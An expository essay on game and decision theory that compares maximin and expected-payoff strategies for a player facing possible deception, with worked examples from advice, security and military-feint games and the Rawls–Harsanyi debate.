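# Worst-Case and Expected-Payoff Strategies for a Player Who May Be Deceived

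## The choice facing a player who may be deceived

A player who acts on what another party says or shows may be deceived, as when a buyer takes a seller's word about a used car or a general reads the enemy's troop movements. Such a player can choose the strategy whose worst possible payoff is highest, which game theorists call the maximin strategy. Or it can estimate how likely deception is and choose the strategy with the highest average payoff on that estimate. The two approaches often lead to different actions. A player can also follow a compromise rule, acting on its beliefs while limiting how much it can lose if they are false.

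The question belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how a single agent should act under uncertainty, and partly to game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on each other's actions. Both apply because the player is uncertain about another party who may be trying to mislead it.

### Payoffs and beliefs in the advice game

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) set out in full in *Multiagent Systems*. If a player's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, outcomes can be given numbers such that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Payoffs differ from sums of money because they already reflect the player's attitude to risk. Most people would take a sure sum of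 nearly a million dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble has the slightly higher average in dollars. For them, the sure sum has the higher average payoff. A payoff of −8 likewise includes however much the player dreads the loss, so a cautious player would be wrong to count that dread again when comparing averages.

The advice game is a small example in which the two approaches disagree. In each round an adviser makes a recommendation, and the player either follows it or refuses it. The player's payoffs are:

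| | Advice is honest | Advice is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 2 | −8 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

A player's belief assigns a probability to each action the other party might take. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is deceptive. Following then has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 2 − 10*p*, and refusing has a payoff of 0. The strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief is called a best response to that belief, or the expected-payoff strategy. If the player thinks that 5% of the advice is deceptive, its best response is to follow, with an expected payoff of 1.5 per round. Following remains the better choice as long as *p* is below 0.2.

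Over 100 rounds at that rate, the player can expect to gain 190 from 95 honest recommendations and lose 40 from five deceptive ones, for a net gain of 150. But the rules of the game don't limit the adviser to a 5% deception rate. If all 100 recommendations are deceptive, a player who follows every one loses 800.

Maximin makes no use of *p*. For each strategy *s* open to the player, it looks for the reply *t* by the other party that makes the player's expected payoff *u*(*s*, *t*) as low as possible, and then it picks the strategy for which this lowest figure is highest:

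security level = max over *s* of [ min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ]

The strategies in this formula include mixed ones, in which the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the player follows the advice with probability *q*, a deceptive adviser can limit the player's expected payoff to −8*q*. This is highest when *q* is zero, so the maximin strategy is to always refuse, and the security level is 0.

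A player who believes 5% of the advice is bad gives up 1.5 a round in expectation by refusing it, or 150 over 100 rounds, in exchange for the guarantee. This loss depends on the player's belief: a player who thinks half the advice is bad gives up nothing, because refusing is then its best response.

Regret, a related measure, is the difference between what a player earned and what a named alternative would have earned. A player who follows deceptive advice has a regret of 8 relative to refusing, and one who refuses honest advice has a regret of 2 relative to following. An action with a low worst-case payoff does not always have a high worst-case regret. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a game in which one action pays either 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on the other player, and the alternative pays 2 or 1 in the same two cases. A maximin player picks the alternative because its worst-case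 payoff is slightly higher. If the other player then makes the move that would have paid 100, the regret is 98.

### Why a maximin strategy may have to randomise

The player of the advice game gains no security by randomising, since one fixed action is already the safest. Randomising does add security in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

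A first player who always shows heads loses 1 a round to an opponent who knows it and always shows tails. Always showing tails is no better. If the first player shows heads with probability *h*, the expected payoff is *h* − (1 − *h*), or 2*h* − 1, when the opponent shows heads, and 1 − 2*h* when the opponent shows tails. These payoffs are negatives of each other, so the lower one is never above zero and equals zero only when *h* is one half. At *h* = 0.6, for instance, the opponent can show tails and win 0.2 a round on average. The maximin strategy is therefore to toss the coin fairly, and the security level is 0.

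An opponent gains nothing by learning the player's maximin strategy. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, maximin is defined as if the player had to commit to a strategy first and the others could study it before choosing the reply that hurts the player most. They see the probabilities but not how the coin falls. The player therefore needs to hide only the result of each toss until both have shown their coins.

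However, the guarantee applies only to the *expected* payoff. Someone who tosses a fair coin for ten rounds will lose all ten about once in a thousand tries, even if no one outwits them. Refusing in the advice game, by contrast, always gives a payoff of exactly 0.

If the first player in the same game instead acts on a belief that the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, its best response is to always show heads, which earns an average of 0.2 a round if the belief is right. An opponent who anticipates this can always show tails and win 1 a round.

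In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the second player can hold the first to their security level, the most the first player can guarantee on average. This follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. In a Nash equilibrium of such a game, where both players' strategies are best responses to each other, each player therefore earns exactly their security level. In general-sum games, where the players' interests may partly overlap, equilibrium payoffs can exceed security levels. In a standard example, a couple want to see a film together but prefer different films. Each gets 2 from seeing their own choice together, 1 from seeing the other's choice together, and 0 from going separately. The most that either can guarantee alone is an average of 2/3, which is less than either gets from going together to either film.

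The advice game is zero-sum if the adviser gains exactly what the player loses. Such an adviser has no reason to give honest advice that the player will follow, whereas a colleague who shares in the player's success has good reason to. The player often does not know which kind of adviser it has.

### What a deceiver can misrepresent

Deception is narrower than error and is not the same as lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of its words. Deception depends on what the hearer comes to believe. Roughly, a message is deceptive if it leaves the hearer further from the truth than some other message would have. Suppose a piece of advice is bad, and the adviser could have said something that left the player 50% sure of this. If the adviser instead says something that leaves the player only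 5% sure, the message is deceptive by this definition, even if every word is true. Conversely, a seller's inflated claims deceive nobody if buyers expect the inflation and discount it.

Sobel also notes that a receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it, so refusing all advice is safe in that sense. His definition of deception includes kind deceptions, such as a doctor withholding the details of a terminal diagnosis. Self-interested deception is the kind that matters to a player choosing between maximin and expected payoff. In this kind, one party tries to make another believe something false and act on it to the deceiver's advantage.

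A player can form a false belief without being deceived. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) uses "misperception" for a mistaken view of the game that comes from imperfect or prejudiced observation, and "deception" for one that another player has caused. In the advice game, bad advice loses the player 8 whether it results from misperception or deception, but a deceiver can choose when to deceive.

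A deceiver may misrepresent what it is about to do. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) uses the example of the Allied landings of 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked at Normandy. In his model, an attacker sends a costless message about where it will strike, and then attacker and defender choose at the same time. The attacker wins *a*, which is greater than 1, for attacking an undefended Calais, 1 for attacking an undefended Normandy, and nothing for attacking a defended place. The defender loses whatever the attacker wins. If both sides are fully rational, the message carries no information and the defender ignores it. With *a* at 1.4, the defender guards Normandy about 42% of the time and Calais about 58%, and loses about 0.58 on average wherever the attack falls. This is its maximin strategy, worked out as in matching pennies. A defender who believes the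 message loses 1 if the attacker announces Calais and attacks Normandy, and 1.4 if it does the reverse. To explain why an attacker would lie, Crawford has to add players who are less than fully rational, some of whom believe what they hear.

Misrepresenting one's aims, or more generally what type of player one is, takes longer. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a player deciding how far to trust someone whose motives it does not know. Only actions can show reliability, so a party earns trust through a record of accurate information or useful service, and at some point it may benefit more from exploiting that trust than from keeping it. An adviser in the advice game could give true recommendations for 60 rounds and then deceive the player in the 61st, relying on the trust those recommendations had earned.

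Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated a sender deceiving a receiver about its type over 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round the sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the split, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender is either making offers at random or pursuing its own profit. Rejecting a low offer may push a profit-seeker to offer more but has no effect on a random sender, so a receiver facing a random sender does best to accept everything. A sender that can predict how the receiver will reason opens with a generous offer that a profit-seeker would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, the low offers do not reveal the deception. The sender kept 40% to 70% more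 than the receiver expected, and the receiver did not change its behaviour.

Alon and colleagues measure the damage from deception as regret relative to a player who could have seen through the bluff. The victim cannot calculate this regret while the deception lasts, so they substitute the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got, which it can observe.

The payoffs a player sees can also be false. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) models this with the actual game, *G*⁰, and a game for each player as that player sees it (*G*¹, *G*² and so on). In the simplest class, these games have the same players and actions and differ only in their payoffs. A second experiment by Alon and colleagues also uses games that differ only in their payoffs. Chance selects one of two payoff tables for a zero-sum game, only one player knows which, and the other has to infer it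 from the informed player's behaviour.

False payoffs undermine maximin in a way that false promises do not. A player calculates its security level from the payoff table, so the level holds against any action by the other party only if the table is correct. Suppose the player of the advice game believes that each refusal has a payoff of 0, when the payoff is actually −3. It will refuse 100 times, believing that its security level is 0, and lose 300. A maximin player can protect itself by taking the minimum over every table it considers possible as well as over the other party's actions. If the payoff for refusing might be −3, the maximin strategy is still to refuse, but the security level falls to −3.

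### Four positions

There are four main positions on how a player who may be deceived should act. The first is to play maximin in every round, whatever the player believes about the other party, which guarantees at least its security level. The second is to maximise expected payoff by playing the best response to its beliefs, accepting losses if those beliefs are wrong. The third is to act on its beliefs only as far as its worst-case expected payoff in each round stays within a chosen loss allowance, ε, of the security level. The fourth is to maximise expected payoff until accumulated losses cross a set limit, then switch to a loss-limiting strategy such as maximin or refusal to deal.

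## The case for guaranteeing a minimum payoff

The main argument for maximin is that a deceiver profits by changing the player's beliefs about the deceiver, and a maximin player's choice does not depend on those beliefs. In the advice game, a player who always refuses will still refuse after 60 honest recommendations, even if they have led the player to trust the adviser.

A player who learns from an opponent's past behaviour lacks the protection of a guaranteed minimum payoff. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who expects the opponent to keep choosing each action as often as it has so far. In one game, the opponent needs only two preparatory moves to lure this player into an action that loses an amount *B*, which can be arbitrarily large. If the player had instead tossed a fair coin between its other two actions in every round,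 its expected payoff would have been 0 whatever the opponent did.

### The minimax theorem and Wald's rule

A guarantee is worth little if it is much lower than what the player could have earned. In zero-sum games, von Neumann's minimax theorem limits how far this can happen. Let *X* be the player's mixed strategy, *Y* the opponent's, and *u*(*X*, *Y*) the player's expected payoff. In the form given by MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, the theorem is:

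max over *X* of [ min over *Y* of *u*(*X*, *Y*) ] = min over *Y* of [ max over *X* of *u*(*X*, *Y*) ] = *v*

The left side is the player's security level. The middle term is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to if the player sees the opponent's mixed strategy before choosing its own. The two are equal, so a player who must reveal its strategy first can guarantee as much as one who sees the opponent's strategy first. Good intelligence about a competent opponent's intentions therefore does not raise the player's average payoff.

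In Crawford's model of the Normandy landings, maximin limits the defender's average loss to about 0.58. The attacker can guarantee winning the same amount on average by attacking Calais 5/12 of the time and Normandy 7/12. If the defender guards Calais, the attacker wins 1 at Normandy 7/12 of the time. If the defender guards Normandy, the attacker wins 1.4 at Calais 5/12 of the time. Both average 7/12, or about 0.58. The defender cannot reduce this loss by acting on a theory about the attacker's plans, and so gives up nothing by playing maximin. The defender gives something up only if the attacker plays less well or the two sides' interests partly overlap.

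The statistician Abraham Wald extended the reasoning to choices in which the player may have no opponent. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers someone who must make a decision, such as whether to accept a lot of manufactured goods, without knowing the probability distribution behind the data. A decision function is a plan for what to inspect and what to decide after each possible result. Its risk is its average loss, including the cost of inspection, which depends on the true distribution. Wald's minimax solution is the plan whose highest risk across the possible distributions is as low as possible. He contrasts it with a Bayes solution, which minimises the average risk under some assumed probabilities for the distributions. The minimax solution corresponds to a maximin strategy, and the Bayes solution to an expected-payoff strategy.

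Wald showed that a statistical decision problem can be treated as a zero-sum game and proved the minimax theorem for a broad class of these games, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* notes. A common objection to the minimax rule is that nature, which takes the opponent's part in the game, is not trying to make the statistician lose. The objection is much weaker when another party chooses what the player gets to inspect.

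Suppose a large lot is worth buying if fewer than 20% of the items are defective, and a buyer who decides wrongly loses 0.1 for each percentage point between the true figure and 20%. The buyer inspects two items at random and accepts the lot if both are sound. This plan always rejects an entirely defective lot, but it accepts a lot that is 47% defective 28% of the time. The buyer's average loss on such a lot is 0.76, the highest possible under this plan. A supplier who knows the plan and profits from the buyer's losses will send a lot like that one, so the worst case is also the most realistic forecast of the buyer's average loss.

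### Rawls's three conditions

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) contains the best-known use of maximin in philosophy. Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, abilities or aims. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for all, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefited everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. He also argues that they would reject the principle of utility, because it might give some people worse lives for the sake of a larger total of well-being.

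Rawls does not recommend maximin for every choice. He thinks it rational when three conditions hold:

1. The person choosing has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
2. The maximin option leads to an outcome the person can live with, so that they care little about what they might gain above it.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes the person could hardly accept.

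A deceiver can deliberately bring about the first condition. The player's evidence about the adviser's honesty comes from the adviser. An honest adviser and a patient deceiver would both give 60 good recommendations, so that record is a poor guide to whether the 61st will be good.

The other two conditions depend on the stakes. A retired couple with a sufficient pension meet both if a stranger invites them to put their house into an investment scheme, because they can do without the extra money and could not bear to lose the house. Someone deciding whether to bet the price of a coffee on a stranger's tip does not meet the third condition, since the loss would be easy to bear. The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin lets even a very improbable disaster determine the choice. This objection is hardest to answer when Rawls's conditions fail.

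### Evidence that the other party controls

A player following maximin can sometimes use what it sees. In *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000) worked out when evidence is worth using in a zero-sum game based on an air strike. An attacker, the player who may be deceived, chooses one of two equally valuable targets, A and B, and a defender divides three defence units between them. The attacker loses nothing by attacking an undefended target, *c*₁ if the target has one unit, *c*₂ if it has two, and 1 if it has all three, where 0 < *c*₁ ≤ *c*₂ < 1.

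| Attacker's cost | Three units at A | Three at B | Two at A, one at B | One at A, two at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 0 | *c*₂ | *c*₁ |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |

In the first version of the game, the attacker knows nothing about where the units are. If it tosses a fair coin to pick a target, its expected cost is 1/2 when the defender puts all three units together and (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 when the defender splits them. The defender can choose the arrangement with the higher expected cost, and can toss its own coin to decide which target gets more units. The value of the game is therefore max{(*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2, 1/2}. For example, if *c*₁ is 0.3 and *c*₂ is 0.9, the defender splits its units and the attacker's expected cost is 0.6.

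In the second version, the defender may reveal the position of one unit, and the attacker sees nothing else. Hespanha and his colleagues call an attacker naive if it avoids the target where it sees a unit. The defender can exploit this by placing two hidden units at one target and one visible unit at the other. The naive attacker then always goes to the better-defended target, at a cost of 0.9. An attacker that expects this trick and strikes where it sees a unit does no better, because the defender can put all three units at one target and reveal one, which gives that attacker a cost of 1.

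A blind attacker, which tosses a coin and ignores what it has seen, still has an expected cost of 0.6. No way of reading the signals can guarantee it a lower cost, because the defender can always reveal nothing, which returns both sides to the first version of the game. The defender gains nothing from its signals either. In one equilibrium, it reveals a unit at the weaker target half the time and at the stronger target the other half, and the attacker learns nothing from the sighting.

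The third version gives the attacker sensors that the defender can influence but not control. A sensor detects each hidden unit with probability *q* and each visible unit with a probability *p* that is at least as high. (These letters have nothing to do with the *p* and *q* of the advice game.) The sensor registers a target as defended if it detects at least one unit there. Two hidden units set it off with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², which equals 2*q* − *q*². Hespanha and colleagues call the sensors reliable when

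2*q* − *q*² ≥ *p*

The sensors are reliable if two hidden units at the stronger target are at least as likely to be noticed as one visible unit at the weaker target. If each hidden unit is detected half the time, the chance of noticing at least one of the two is 75%, so the sensors are reliable as long as visible units are detected no more than 75% of the time.

Let *r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)³, the chance of detecting three hidden units, and let *e* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)(2*q* − *q*² − *p*).

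| Case | Attacker's maximin strategy | Attacker's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sensors | Naive | max{1 − *r*, *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *e*}/2 |
| Unreliable sensors, *c*₁ + *c*₂ ≥ 1 | Blind | (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 |
| Unreliable sensors, *c*₁ + *c*₂ < 1 | A mixture of naive and blind | 1/2 − (1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂)*r* / [2(*r* − *e*)] |

With *q* at 0.5, *p* at 0.6 and the same costs as before, the defender can still deceive the attacker sometimes, but the sensors are right more often than they are wrong. The attacker should therefore go where it detects nothing, which lowers its expected cost from 0.6 to 0.555.

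Now suppose that *q* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.8. The sensors are unreliable because one visible unit sets off a sensor more often (80% of the time) than two hidden units do (51%). The defender puts two hidden units at one target and one unit at the other, which it leaves visible 42% of the time. The sensor at the weaker target then goes off with probability 0.58 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.8, or 0.51, the same as at the stronger target. The readings therefore carry no information, and the attacker's expected cost is 0.6 again. If the attacker trusted its sensors anyway, the defender could leave the single unit visible every time and raise that cost to about 0.69.

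Unreliable sensors are still useful if deception requires the defender to weaken its position. With the same sensors but *c*₁ lowered to 0.1 and *c*₂ to 0.5, the defender would prefer to put all three units together. However, the sensors detect this 66% of the time, and the defender can mislead the attacker only by splitting its units. The attacker's maximin strategy is to follow the sensors about 52% of the time and ignore them otherwise, which reduces its expected cost from 0.5 to 0.33.

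A maximin player can therefore use evidence to the extent that the other party cannot fake it or would lose more than it gained by faking it. But the attacker needs to know *p* and *q* to work out that extent. If the defender's camouflage is better than the attacker thinks, the real guaranteed payoff may be lower than the calculated one.

### Opponents who imitate other aims

Security agencies often try to learn what attackers want from records of past attacks. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) studies how an attacker would exploit this. In the paper's model, a defender with a limited number of guards sets the probability of guarding each target. The attacker knows these probabilities and attacks one target. The attacker can also consistently act as if it had different payoffs. The defender then learns these false payoffs and adopts the strategy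 that would be best against an attacker who really had them.

Nguyen and Xu prove that an attacker free to imitate any payoffs does best by leading the defender to play maximin. This holds for any true payoffs the attacker may have. Their example has one guard and three targets:

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if the attacked target is guarded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
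| Defender, if it is unguarded | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, if it is guarded | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker, if it is unguarded | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender guards each target a third of the time. The attacker strikes target 3, and each side has an expected payoff of 1/3. A deceptive attacker acts as if it cared most about hurting the defender. The defender responds with its maximin strategy, guarding target 1 two-thirds of the time, target 2 one-third of the time, and target 3 never. This strategy guarantees the defender an expected payoff of at least −1/3, its security level. The attacker then strikes target 3 and earns 1, while the defender gets 0.

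The attacker would earn even more if target 1 were unguarded, but it cannot bring this about by imitation. The defender loses 3 there, so it would always do better to move some protection back from the other targets. The attacker can only choose among strategies that the defender would have no reason to change. Of these, the one that leaves the attacker's real target least protected is the defender's maximin strategy.

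The theorem supports maximin less than it first appears to. A defender who played maximin from the start would also get 0 from this attacker, so the defender loses nothing by learning, even when the attacker deceives it. If the attacker is honest, the defender gets 1/3 by learning and 0 by playing maximin. The theorem does show that a defender cannot expect to benefit from studying an opponent with unlimited freedom to imitate.

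The result also depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu give a counterexample with the same payoffs as the couple choosing a film. One partner commits to a choice first, and the other pretends to care only about which film they see, not about going together. The first partner gives in and gets 1, which is half the payoff against an honest partner but more than the 2/3 that maximin guarantees. In zero-sum security games, by contrast, the attacker gains nothing by pretending to have different payoffs.

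A defender's losses from learning can be much larger. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, consider a defender who fits a standard model of imperfectly rational behaviour to the attacker's record. In this model, the probability of attacking a target is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*U*, where *U* is the attacker's expected payoff there. When λ is zero the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it chooses the best target more and more reliably. A deceptive attacker picks a λ to imitate. In their example the defender can protect one of two targets, with these payoffs to the defender:

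| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect target 1 | 10 | −100 |
| Protect target 2 | −20 | 1 |

An honest attacker would strike target 1 even when the defender always protects it, so the defender gets 10. If the attacker strikes at random instead, the defender infers that λ is zero. Protecting target 1 would now give the defender an average of −45, so it protects target 2 and gets −9.5. The attacker's payoff rises from 1 to 4.5.

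Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defender who ignores the possibility of deception may suffer an arbitrarily large loss. If the −20 and −100 in the example were ten times as large, an honest attacker would still give the defender 10, but the same deception would leave it with −99.5. However, these losses are measured against what the defender would get from an honest attacker, and maximin would not have prevented them. In the original table, the maximin strategy protects target 1 about 16% of the time and guarantees only about −15.2, which is worse than the deceived defender's −9.5.

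Maximin gives the defender a higher payoff if the attacker stops imitating once the defender has settled on protecting target 2. The attacker can then hold the defender's payoff to −20 by always attacking target 1. The model excludes this by assuming that the attacker keeps imitating, but an attacker that returns over many rounds need not do so.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose an alternative to learning naively or playing maximin. Before seeing the data, the defender commits to a rule that assigns a strategy to each value of λ it might learn. It chooses this rule assuming that the attacker will imitate whichever value gives the attacker the highest payoff. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the defender's losses from deception.

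### When the payoff table is false

Like the player of the advice game who did not know that each refusal lowered its payoff by 3, a maximin player can lose its guarantee if a deceiver falsifies the payoff table. Poston (2015), in *Generation of Strategies for Environmental Deception in Two-Player Normal-Form Games*, calls this environmental deception and gives the example of an aircraft that releases flares to draw a heat-seeking missile away. The deceiver does not change the real payoffs, and it gains only because the victim plays a strategy suited to a different game. Poston also notes that a very small change to a payoff table can abruptly change the best strategy.

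Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, calculate how much of the guaranteed payoff a player keeps when deceived. A deceiver knows the true payoff table and shows the victim an altered one. The alterations for each of the victim's actions can total at most Δ, a limit the victim knows. A trusting victim plays maximin on the table it sees, while a suspicious victim looks for the strategy with the best worst case over all the true tables that could have produced the altered one.

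The two victims choose the same strategies. For any strategy the victim adopts, the worst possibility is that the deceiver has used its whole allowance to falsify the payoffs for the one action it intends to take. Each of the victim's actions then yields Δ less than the table shows, so every strategy's worst case falls by the same amount and their ranking does not change. Suspicion only corrects the victim's estimate of its security level, which is the value of the announced game minus Δ. If the announced value is 1.5 and Δ is 1, the victim can count on 0.5. If the falsification has no limit, the victim has no guaranteed minimum.

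A small lie can lower the victim's guaranteed payoff only slightly, even if it changes the victim's strategy abruptly. If the lie changes each payoff in the table by at most Δ, the announced value is at most Δ below the victim's true security level. The victim's real guarantee is at most Δ below the announced value, and therefore at most 2Δ below the true security level.

Suspicion can change the player's choice if some payoffs are more doubtful than others. Suppose the player of the advice game is certain about the payoffs for following but thinks the payoff for refusing might really be −10. The worst case for following is −8, so the maximin strategy is now to follow, even if the adviser is sure to deceive.

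Maximin is also predictable, which helps anyone who can falsify the payoff table. Gould and Vamvoudakis show that a deceiver who knows nothing about how the victim chooses cannot guarantee a gain from a false table, since the victim might still pick the right strategy for the true game. But a deceiver who knows that the victim plays maximin can work out which false table will lead the victim to the most harmful strategy. In simulations on 100 random games with five actions per player, the deceiver's average gain grew as Δ increased.

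A deceiver can mislead the victim without showing them a payoff table. In the zero-sum experiment by Alon and colleagues, the informed player can act as a simpler player would under the other payoff table, which leads the victim to infer the wrong table. The players see their payoffs only after the last of the 12 rounds, so the victim cannot use them to correct the mistake.

A player with the right table may still miscalculate its worst case because the game is too long to analyse in full. Hespanha's later chapter, *Application and Value of Deception*, describes a player who can look only a fixed number of moves ahead. An opponent who can see further may offer it a line of play that looks safe up to that point but turns out badly afterwards. Human chess players regularly beat early computer programs this way.

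## The case for maximising expected payoff, especially at low stakes

A maximin player gives up whatever it could have gained by trusting an honest party. The more it gives up, the stronger the case for maximising expected payoff. How much it gives up depends on how likely deception is and how much the player stands to gain or lose.

### The break-even probability of deception

Let *g* be the amount a player gains by following honest advice and *l* the amount it loses by following deceptive advice, both compared with refusing. If the advice is deceptive with probability *p*, following it beats refusing by (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl* on average. This is positive when

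*p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of deception. In the advice game *g* is 2 and *l* is 8, so the break-even probability is 0.2. A player who follows deceptive advice loses four times what they would gain by following honest advice, so they should follow the advice only if honesty is more than four times as likely as deception.

The comparison with refusing matters because refusing may also bring a loss. If each refusal had a payoff of −3, following honest advice would leave the player 5 better off than refusing, and following deceptive advice would leave it 5 worse off. The break-even probability would rise to 0.5.

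The price of the guarantee is the expected payoff that a player gives up by playing maximin instead of the expected-payoff strategy. When maximin means refusing and *p* is below the break-even probability *b*,

price of the guarantee = (*g* + *l*)(*b* − *p*)

At 5% deception this is 10 × 0.15, or 1.5 a round. At 19% it is 0.1, and from 20% upwards it is zero.

A player can act well on a rough estimate of *p*. Someone who thinks that 5% of the advice is deceptive when the real figure is 15% still gains 0.5 a round by following it. The player loses by following it only if the real figure is above 20%. The loss grows by 0.1 a round for each percentage point above that, reaching 0.5 at 25% and 8 at 100%.

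The player also does not have to settle on a single estimate of how often the adviser deceives. Suppose it is 90% confident that the adviser deceives 1% of the time, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser deceives half the time. The probability that the next recommendation is deceptive is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, so the player should follow the recommendation.

### Remote disasters

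Securing the guarantee can mean giving up a great deal when the worst case is unlikely. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. A maximin player compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, and so must stay in New York however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that the same reasoning would stop anyone from ever crossing a street or getting married.

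Suppose that the Chicago job is worth 1 more than the New York job, and that dying is worth 100,000 less. Flying then breaks even if the probability of a crash is about one in 100,000. If the real risk is one in ten million, the expected gain from flying is 0.99, which a maximin player gives up by not flying.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the probability of a crash approaches zero, the value of taking the flight should approach the value of a flight that is certain to arrive. Under maximin, it stays at the value of death until the probability is exactly zero. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its expected payoff equals or nearly equals the best available.

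Harsanyi also gives examples about fairness, such as whether a doctor with one dose of antibiotic should treat a basically healthy patient or one with terminal cancer. In a postscript he quotes Rawls's reply that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to small-scale decisions like the doctor's. Harsanyi answers that scale is irrelevant, since a whole country faces the same choice when it allocates scarce medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients.

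This exchange concerns judging a distribution by its worst-off member, so it does not settle what a player who may be deceived should do. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the criterion for judging distributions and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". He did not recommend the rule for choices like the one about the flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he defended it for choosing a society's basic principles because that choice is grave and cannot be repeated or renegotiated. The entry compares using the rule there to buying insurance, which is sensible even for people who enjoy risk. It concedes that maximin is irrational in most uncertain choices, particularly when people can recoup their losses and choose again.

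Rawls also came to think that the first of his three conditions, having no sound basis for estimating probabilities, mattered much less than the other two. This weakens the case for using maximin against a deceiver. A deceiver can easily make the player's probability estimates unreliable, but on Rawls's later view that does little to justify maximin unless the safe option is acceptable and the other options risk unacceptable losses.

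Under complete ignorance, Harsanyi treats every possibility as equally likely. In the advice game this means setting *p* at 0.5, well above the break-even probability, so a follower of Harsanyi would refuse the advice, as a maximin player would. If honest advice gained 8 and deceptive advice lost 2, the break-even probability would be 0.8. Harsanyi's follower would then accept the advice, but the maximin player would still refuse it.

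An adviser may deceive more often after learning that the player follows its advice, whereas a plane is no more likely to crash because a passenger trusts it. The *p* in the formula must therefore be the probability of deception by an adviser who expects to be believed. A long record of honest advice to a sceptical player may be a poor guide to *p*.

### Whether low stakes justify taking the risk

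It seems natural that a player should worry less about deception when little is at stake. But multiplying every payoff by the same constant *k* leaves the break-even probability where it was:

*kg* / (*kg* + *kl*) = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If honest advice pays 0.02 and deceptive advice −0.08, the player should still refuse whenever deception is more than 20% likely. At 5% deception, the expected payoff given up for the guarantee falls from 1.5 to 0.015 a round, but the losses it protects against shrink in the same proportion.

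Low stakes can make a difference when the amounts are sums of money, which, unlike payoffs, leave out the player's attitude to risk. A common way to model a risk-averse player is to let the payoff from having wealth *w* be the natural logarithm of *w*. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount to the payoff, so losing a given sum hurts more than gaining it helps. For a player with wealth *W* who stands to gain *g* or lose *l* in money, the break-even probability is

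ln(1 + *g*/*W*) / [ln(1 + *g*/*W*) − ln(1 − *l*/*W*)]

With a wealth of 1,000 and the same four-to-one ratio of loss to gain throughout, the results are:

| Gain if honest | Loss if deceptive | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.199 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.157 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.102 |
| 240 | 960 | 0.063 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 0 |

When the stakes are small compared with the player's wealth, risk aversion hardly matters. Raising the stakes from 2 and 8 to 20 and 80 lowers the break-even probability by less than one percentage point. Raising them to 200 and 800 roughly halves the break-even probability, so a player who thinks deception is 15% likely should follow the advice at the lowest stakes but reject it at the highest.

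However, the break-even probability never rises above 0.2, no matter how small the stakes are. Low stakes remove a reason for extra caution, but they don't make advice worth following if it loses money on average. Even when only a few dollars are at stake, a player who follows advice that is 30% likely to be deceptive loses a little money on average each time.

In the last row, deceptive advice would cost the player everything. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so this player refuses any risk of total loss, however small. The player therefore behaves like a maximin player and faces the same objection, that they would never board the plane to Chicago if dying counts as losing everything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions rule out infinitely bad outcomes for this reason. If the player instead treats ruin as a very large but finite loss, the break-even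 probability is tiny but above zero.

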